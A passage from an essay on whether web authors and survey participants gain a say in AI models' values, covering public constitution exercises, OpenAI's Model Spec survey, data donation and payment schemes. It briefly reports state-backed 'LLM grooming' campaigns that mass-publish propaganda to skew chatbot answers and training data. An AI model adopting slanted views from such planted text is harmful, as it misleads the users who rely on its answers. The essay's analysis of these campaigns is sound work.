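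Alexander paid for part of it with a $5,000 grant. He had ended a sceptical blog post by joking that if stories about bad AI make AI bad, a few thousand books about good AI would solve the problem. *Here's an Idea for You* (2025) quotes his announcement of the grant, in which he admits that he thought he was joking at the time.

In *Silicon Morality Plays*, Silverbook reports that the 5,000 novels are finished. They retell existing plots with a helpful AI companion added, much like the rewritten fiction that had little effect in Tice's experiment. He then generated 40,000 short stories about angelic beings who are always good to humans, so that researchers could train a model on them and then tell it that it was one of these beings. *Special Persona Training* reports a mildly positive result, but blunt, repetitive statements that the beings are always good seemed to work better than stories.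 Branwen had expected something like this. He argues that models must learn to keep fiction separate from reality, because they never advise people who are late for work to travel by Floo powder, as wizards do in *Harry Potter*.

Silverbook's two collections come to about a billion tokens, as much as 750 people would produce if each wrote a million words. This weakens the comparison with voting, because elections depend on limiting how many ballots each person can cast, and publishing has no such limit.

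Another campaign is more like a petition. *Make the future non-human beings deserve*, a post from two groups concerned with animals and AI, invites people to spend thirty seconds typing a prompt on a website. The site generates an essay or story about an AI that protects animals and scores it by how strongly it activates patterns linked to compassion in a small model. The groups plan to offer the best pieces directly to AI labs as training data. A similar essay contest, *Hyperstition for Animals*, told entrants that their writing "directly shapes that future".

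The participants share an intention, like Lovett and Zuehl's joint authors and unlike most web authors. Their offer to the labs also raises the decision with the people who make that decision. If a lab's staff discussed whether their model should care more about animals and then turned the offer down, the campaign would have had a say, and everyone who knowingly joined it would have had a small part in that say. If the lab used the stories only because they raised a test score, the campaign would have had an effect without its views being considered. For having a say, the letter that comes with the stories therefore matters more than the stories, and the groups could send it alone.

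### Voice, lobbying or manipulation?

At least one government is also trying to influence AI through published text. *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (Gault, 2026) describes the Hanover Institute, which published more than 100 articles in under a month. Israel pays for the institute, which is run by an American advertising firm that sells ways to influence chatbots. A notice at the foot of every page names the firm, which files reports with the US Department of Justice. This disclosure makes the project look like lobbying, since anyone who visits the site can find out who is behind it. But someone who gets the institute's claims from a chatbot may never see the notice.

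Other campaigns hide their source altogether. Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show*, report on leaked papers from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under American, British and EU sanctions. The company planned imitation encyclopedias, news outlets and fake think tanks to influence people and chatbots, and one plan set a target of "training" six AI platforms a month. The American Sunlight Project, in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, calls this LLM grooming, meaning the mass production of false stories to manipulate models' answers.

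The Moscow planners meet the conditions of intention and awareness as fully as Branwen does, and even have named targets. But their plan depends on avoiding uptake. Unlike a petitioner, who hopes officials will look closely at her petition, they need developers not to look closely at their pages. Branwen and Silverbook published their plans under the names they are known by, so neither is deceiving a developer. Branwen also advises against trying to trick models, partly because he thinks they will detect it.

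*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains why the team behind a European model removed Russian state propaganda from its training data. It argues that Russian-language text on some topics is one-sided because the law suppresses the alternatives, so it isn't a guide to what people there really think. The team considered this material and rejected it because of how it came about. Their filter may also have removed posts by Russians who sincerely agree with their government.

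*Puppets or partners?* (2026) discusses a harder case, in which real people post messages that an AI has written for them in many different versions. If they hold the view and say they are acting together, this is like a union helping its members write to their employer. But if the messages are varied to make one campaign look like thousands of independent opinions, they mislead anyone who counts them.

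The evidence shows why it would be a mistake to sort these cases by how well they work. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 4.0% for answers in Latvian. Yet the Pravda network, a covert group of sites that publishes millions of articles a year, supplied only 1% of those citations. Most came from Russia's openly official media and institutions.

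State media also affect models through training. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) show this with six studies and report that commercial models describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. In some languages, state media supply a large share of all the web text a model could learn from. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts that share at 17.8% for Uyghur. Most of the journalists were presumably writing for human readers, many of them before anyone thought of influencing a chatbot.

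Having an effect on AI values is not the same as having a say in them. If it were, these journalists would have a larger say than almost any blogger, and someone whose petition failed would have none. If the Moscow plan started to work, it would become a more serious problem, but it still wouldn't be a petition.

### Keeping text out

Many people want their writing to have no effect on AI. They can opt out where a company allows it, block crawlers, delete old posts or stop publishing online. Archive of Our Own (AO3), a non-profit library of fan fiction, could only partly protect its stories from copying. Badger's *Corpus Realism* recounts that the organisation behind AO3 found the stories in Common Crawl's data and, in December 2022, added code asking Common Crawl not to copy the site again. It also limited how fast visitors could download pages. In May 2023 it told its writers that it couldn't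 block all copying without also blocking legitimate readers, and couldn't remove their stories from existing datasets.

Common Crawl may well have honoured the request from then on. But nearly three years later, Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that Common Crawl had been telling publishers it was removing their content, even though its files hadn't changed since 2016. Common Crawl replied that its archive's format doesn't allow deletion. Deleting a post therefore does little once a crawler has copied it and, as Badger points out, a crawler only has to get past an author's defences once.

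When a crawler obeys such a request, the website's operator decides whether it copies the site. But the request contains no view about what a model should value. AO3's code would have been the same whether its writers thought chatbots were too prudish or not prudish enough.

The organisation also argued to the US Copyright Office that people should be able to opt out of AI training. That was voice, but like the novelist's email about Books3, it concerned the use of text rather than AI values. The organisation could have made the same argument without blocking any crawlers.

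Withholding text can even work against the person who does it. If people who care about hens are more likely to block crawlers than egg producers are, models will learn about cages mostly from egg producers. Withholding could instead help someone who writes about the dangers of AI. If she suspects that her warnings make models more deceptive, she might block AI crawlers so that only people read them. She would be trying to influence AI values by withholding her text, but she would have no more of a say than the man with the acorns, because no developer would know what she wanted.

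So the reader who asked WIRED whether opting out would reduce their influence needn't worry much. They would lose a tiny influence whose direction they probably can't predict, but they wouldn't lose a say, because leaving the text online didn't give them one.

### When does leaving carry a message?

A developer with trillions of tokens of text won't notice that one blog is missing, whereas a baker is left with unsold bread when Hirschman's customer quietly changes bakeries. The women who boycotted the 1911 census were easier to notice because officials expected a form from every household, but nobody has a list of expected blog posts. A company could count the sites that block its crawlers, but it couldn't tell whether their owners wanted payment, privacy, a lighter load on their servers or a different sort of AI.

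People who withhold their text send a message only if somebody tells the developer who they are, why they are refusing, and what would change their minds. Annie Kenney, a leader of the census boycott, did the equivalent in 1911. Suppose 1,000 bloggers with a million words each block Anthropic's crawler and write to the company that they will let it back in when Claude takes animal suffering more seriously. They are asking for a change in Claude's values, and if Anthropic considers their demand, they have a say in the decision.

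Withholding the text wouldn't put much pressure on Anthropic. The missing text would come to about 1.3 billion tokens, less than 0.01% of a collection of 15 trillion, and Anthropic could fill the gap by repeating other documents, as Tice and colleagues did. Refusing puts more pressure on a developer when the text is hard to replace, which is why Reddit can charge AI companies for access. But Reddit holds that bargaining power, and the people who wrote the comments can't use it unless they organise.

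The bloggers' refusal also works against their own goal in a way that an ordinary strike doesn't. Workers who strike for higher wages lose pay, but their absence doesn't itself push wages down, whereas the bloggers' refusal leaves Claude's training data with less writing that is sympathetic to hens. Withholding their posts might convince Anthropic that they are serious, or attract some press. If it does neither, they would do better to send the letter and leave their posts available to the crawler.

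## What would give contributors a say?

AI companies can ignore the letters people send them, but some developers have asked the public for views and set up a procedure for using the answers. Other schemes involve data rather than views, and are meant to improve the terms on which people supply it.

### A constitution written by the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had members of the American public write principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

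The researchers recruited 1,002 adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. The instructions explained that the answers would become rules for training a chatbot. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, and participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add any. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

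The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that training couldn't satisfy, which left 275 statements. (One that they removed said the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing.) Software had sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' probabilities of agreeing:

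GAC = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Group-aware consensus (GAC) multiplies the shares of each group that agree with a statement. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree, the statement scores 0.38, even though most participants support it. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement, which has majority support in both groups, would get in. The researchers chose that cut-off after the vote so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

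Finally, they trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. In this kind of training, an AI model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and reinforcement learning pushes the chatbot towards the chosen answers. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's constitution put more weight on impartiality and on the needs of people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did equally well at maths. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The researchers could not directly measure how closely either model followed its principles.

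The participants met all four conditions. They knew what their answers were for, they were trying to influence how a chatbot would behave, and the researchers read their statements and counted their votes. Someone whose statement missed the cut-off still had a say, just as a losing voter does. But the participants had a say in the values of an experimental model, while Anthropic trained the Claude it sold on its own constitution. The researchers also let the model decide what to do when principles conflict, and many of the difficult questions involve such conflicts.

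Anthropic doesn't present its current constitution as the public's work. Jonathan Zittrain, one of its outside reviewers, said the company has been open that the document isn't a constitution in the sense of "flowing from the governed", according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026).

### What OpenAI accepted and refused

OpenAI's 2025 survey concerned the Model Spec, which applies to the models it sells. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking, without having read the Spec. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

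OpenAI tried two ways of turning these disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns and drafted changes to the Spec. In the other, a researcher read what participants had written and did the same. Staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy and risks that participants hadn't been asked to think about. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports some of the results. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Many participants also wanted the models to tailor political content more closely, but OpenAI refused because this could enable large-scale political targeting of individuals. It put off a decision on erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research.

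OpenAI rejected the tailored political content that some participants wanted, but it considered their view and gave a reason. This is better evidence that it took participants' views into account than the change it accepted, because a company may accept a suggestion it was going to adopt anyway.

Directedness was weaker, because participants judged particular answers and OpenAI inferred what rules they would want without checking with them. Someone who ranks a campaign speech last may object to chatbots writing campaign speeches, or may just think the speech is bad. OpenAI acknowledges this problem, and also that people may not see such an automated process as legitimate. In January 2026, its researchers addressed part of the problem by releasing a dataset that pairs contested prompts with explicit criteria for judging the answers, so that others can examine why people preferred one answer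 to another (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, *CoVal*, 2026).

ChatGPT users can also give feedback by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. OpenAI used some of this feedback, along with other data, to make GPT-4 less likely than its predecessor to invent facts. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 people and analysed the buttons' design. They conclude that the design encourages quick, individual comments on performance and discourages discussion among users. A user who presses thumbs-down because an answer about hens seems callous at least tells the developer something about its model, but unless she types a reason, nobody can distinguish her complaint from one about a wrong date.

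### Giving data on purpose

Some schemes ask people to donate their data instead of collecting it without telling them. For *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) had 205 Swiss residents question a chatbot in early 2026 about upcoming referendums, using the open-source Swiss model Apertus. They then asked participants whether they would donate their anonymised conversations to help train such a model, and 91.7% said yes.

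About half the participants (102 people) could also set conditions on a dashboard. This made them feel more in control but didn't make them noticeably more likely to donate. Of this group, 68% allowed only academic research, and 60% wanted the researchers to delete their data once it had served its purpose. Willingness may be lower elsewhere, since the researchers found many participants through LinkedIn, universities and personal contacts, and presented the project as non-commercial. The donation was also simulated, and participants learned only afterwards that nobody's conversation had been stored. Older and less educated participants were less likely to agree to donate, so a model trained on donations would learn less from them.

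Donation meets the awareness condition, which scraping usually doesn't, and partly meets the intention condition. When Wildemann and Ambach asked what had mattered most, the most common answers were improving the chatbot and supporting democracy. A donor also gives her words to a particular project for a stated purpose, but she doesn't tell the project what the chatbot should value. Suppose she asked the chatbot what a referendum would do to her pension. Her question wouldn't show whether she thinks a chatbot should volunteer the other side's arguments, and the project would only use it as training data. If she limits her data to academic research, she has a say in how the project uses it, but not in the chatbot's values.

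Wildemann and Ambach hope donors can eventually help define what "good" means for an AI. They cite a food charity where people worked out together what a matching algorithm should prioritise. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) describe the same project, WeBuildAI, in *Position*. The charity's donors, volunteers, staff and the organisations receiving the food helped design the algorithm. In a test on historical data, it allocated more food to groups serving poor areas than the human dispatchers had. These people had a say in the algorithm's values because they told its designers what it should favour, which they couldn't have done by only handing over the charity's delivery records.

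Mushkani and colleagues want this to become normal. They propose a "Right to AI", a right of people affected by AI to help govern it, and they argue that data should have collective owners because society produces it collectively. They adapt a ladder of citizen participation that Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on planning, published in 1969. On the lowest of their four tiers, people are consumers who can at most fill in a feedback form. Above that, companies take some public input but keep control, and on the next tier governments set the rules. At the top, citizens are in charge, through assemblies and data trusts. (A data trust looks after data for the people who produced it and decides who may use it.)

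The ladder ranks arrangements by who holds power, which isn't quite the same as whether contributors have a say. A government could regulate chatbots strictly without asking any web author's opinion, while a company two tiers from the top could give a thousand people a fair hearing. Even a data trust that negotiates only over price gives its members a say in the price but not in a model's values. Suppose instead that some fan fiction writers put their stories into a trust and vote to license them only to developers whose chatbots will discuss sex frankly with adults. If a developer agrees, the members, including those who voted against the condition, have had a say in its model's values.

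### Payment and credit

Many authors would be happy with payment. A developer that profits from their work may well owe them a share of the profit, and they may deserve credit too, but neither payment nor credit would give them a say in the AI's values.

*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) discusses how companies could acknowledge the works a model used to produce an answer. One proposal it cites would pay creators according to Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings. Each member's share is the average amount they add when they join the group, taken over every order in which the members could have joined.

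Suppose a developer would earn £60 from henhouse advice if it had only our blogger's posts, £40 if it had only a vet's, £80 if it had both and nothing if it had neither. The blogger's posts add £60 if they are added first, and £40 if they are added after the vet's, raising earnings from £40 to £80. Her share is the average, £50, and the same calculation gives the vet £30.

If egg producers used the advice to fit more hens into a shed, and paid well for it, she would earn more, whatever she thinks of cages. A songwriter likewise gets royalties when a supermarket plays her song, but the royalties don't give her a say in what the supermarket sells.

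Payment of this kind would also be difficult to get right. Tracing an answer to particular texts is hard, and Wührl and colleagues point out that it isn't clear what needs a source. The fact that grass is green doesn't need one, a reporter's discovery does, and a writer's style is somewhere in between. Payment is easier with a system built for the purpose. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, describe Ubuntu-AI, one of ten projects to which OpenAI gave $100,000 each in 2023. Its designers worked with African artists on an image generator whose pictures could be traced to particular artists, who would get credit or payment.

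People are owed payment for what they contributed, but the usual reasons for giving them a say have more to do with how a decision affects them. If their say were proportional to their contributions, they would be more like shareholders than citizens. Mushkani and colleagues give four arguments for a Right to AI, and only one depends on people having produced the data. The others are about democratic legitimacy, social justice and people's ability to form their own views, so they apply equally to someone who has never posted anything.

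The table shows how far each of these schemes meets the four conditions for a say in a model's values.

| Scheme | Intention | Awareness | Directedness | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, but for an experimental model | Yes |
| OpenAI's 2025 survey | Mostly | Partly, since people hadn't read the Spec | Partly, since people judged answers rather than rules | Yes, at least for widely shared views |
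| ChatGPT's feedback buttons | Sometimes | Partly | Weak | Unclear |
| Swiss data donation | Partly, since many donors wanted to improve the chatbot | Yes | Weak | No |
| Data trust | Only if members want to influence values | Yes, if members know its terms | Only if it negotiates over values | Only if the developer considers its demands |
| Payment for traced text | Not required | Possibly, but only after the event | No | No |

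### Is asking the public worth it?

Critics of these schemes worry that a company can use them to make its decisions look democratic. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) call this participation-washing in *Beyond Participatory AI*, and point out that people invited to help design an AI system can seldom say that it shouldn't be built. OpenAI's survey is open to this criticism because the company wrote the Spec beforehand, chose the prompts, and could then announce that the public largely agreed with the Spec.

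Even so, people can have a say in a small question without having one in the larger question behind it. A council that lets residents choose the colour of a new bridge gives them a say, and would mislead people only if it then claimed that the residents had approved the bridge. OpenAI's participants had a say in some rules about political and sexual content, but not in whether OpenAI should build more powerful models or what it should train them on.

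Maas and Moreno Inglés think participation needs "teeth", such as regulation, outside audits and different forms of ownership. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would spend three months learning about AI and then pick three constitutions for AI models. AI companies and research groups could propose constitutions, as could members of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. The proposal's teeth are in federal contracting, since a company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three. Council members would have a much stronger say than any survey has given its respondents, and petitioners would have a definite way to get a proposal considered. Everyone else would be in the position that Lovett and Zuehl object to in lottocracy. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People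 Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants a citizens' assembly for the whole world, independent of both AI companies and national governments.

In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) argue that general-purpose models have a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how much the people affected can shape them. When a model might do almost anything for almost anyone, it's hard to know whom to ask or what to ask them. The researchers consider the stakes in Collective Constitutional AI low because participants had no guarantee of how their input would affect the model. They leave scraped web text out of their comparison because they regard it as participation in name only.

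Large exercises also tend to favour whatever people already agree on. A principle about caged hens would probably fail the group-aware test if farmers and animal campaigners fell into different groups, and the model's developers would then have to decide without the public. Moats and Ganguly found that most of the projects OpenAI funded sought consensus on abstract principles. Yet *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a study of 15,000 people in five countries, found that people's preferences vary much more than language models' responses.

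Suresh and colleagues suggest asking narrower questions. They would add a layer of shared rules and tools for one field, such as journalism or medicine, between the general model and each product. People in that field would help govern it. Farmers, vets and animal welfare groups could help govern a similar layer for farming advice. They would still disagree about cages, but they would be discussing a specific question that they know a lot about.

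The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) doubts that the public should be more involved at all, and argues in *Against “Democratizing AI”* that the call for it rests on weak grounds. Democratic participation is expensive and slow, and Maas and Moreno Inglés explain that in his view the expense and delay are justified where there is coercion, for example, or where the effects on people's lives are pervasive. He thinks AI creates no new coercion of its own, whereas a state can make people pay taxes. He also argues that wider participation would duplicate existing institutions, use up resources in ways that lead to injustice, create moral blind spots and fail to fix the injustices that prompted the call. He would rather make the agencies that carry out collective decisions more democratic.

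Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI is coercive in a broader sense, because people can't opt out of a society whose hospitals, banks and courts use it. Electricity is coercive by that standard too, but this may help their case, since democracies regulate electricity. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight sceptical arguments about democratising AI that they consider tempting but mistaken.

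Himmelreich's point about resources is harder to answer. Consultations take time, and the people with the most to complain about usually don't have the most time to spare. But his argument is about whether more people should be involved in more decisions. Even if he is right that AI companies have no duty to give web authors a say, a company that claims to give them one should make sure that it does.

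### The smallest set of changes

A developer could turn a published text into a say without giving up control of its model or holding an election. It would need to provide four things:

1. **Notice.** Authors know, before they contribute, that the developer will use what they write and which model it concerns.
2. **A stated question.** The developer names a decision that it hasn't yet made.
3. **A known rule for using the answers.** The developer announces in advance who will read them, how it will choose which ones to read if there are too many, and what could change as a result.
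4. **Published reasons.** Afterwards, the developer lists the main proposals it rejected and explains why.

Suppose Anthropic announced that it was deciding whether Claude should mention animal welfare when a farmer asks only about costs. It could invite people to publish their answers wherever they liked and send in a link by the end of March. Staff would group the answers by argument, read several from each group, and publish the decision with replies to the main arguments. If our blogger wrote a post and sent in the link, she would have a say, even if Anthropic decided that Claude should stick to costs.

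Notice makes the blogger aware, the question gives her something to address in her post, and the rule commits Anthropic to uptake. She has to supply the intention herself. Uptake in Scudder's sense doesn't require published reasons, but they would help her tell whether Anthropic had considered her argument or ignored it.

Collective Constitutional AI came close to this standard. Its researchers gave notice, asked a question and published examples of statements they excluded, but they chose the cut-off for inclusion only after the vote. OpenAI gave reasons for its refusals, but its participants ranked answers without seeing the rules under discussion.

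The rule also has to deal with people who use language models to send in 10,000 versions of one opinion. If the developer is looking for good arguments, the duplicates do little harm, because staff can group them and consider the argument once. If it is counting supporters, it has to check that each answer comes from a different person, as Huang and colleagues did by recruiting participants through a survey company. A developer that wants both arguments and a count of supporters would do better to collect them separately.

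The blogger would have this say whether or not Claude was trained on her post. If she made her case well in 2019, she could send in a link to that post instead of writing something new.
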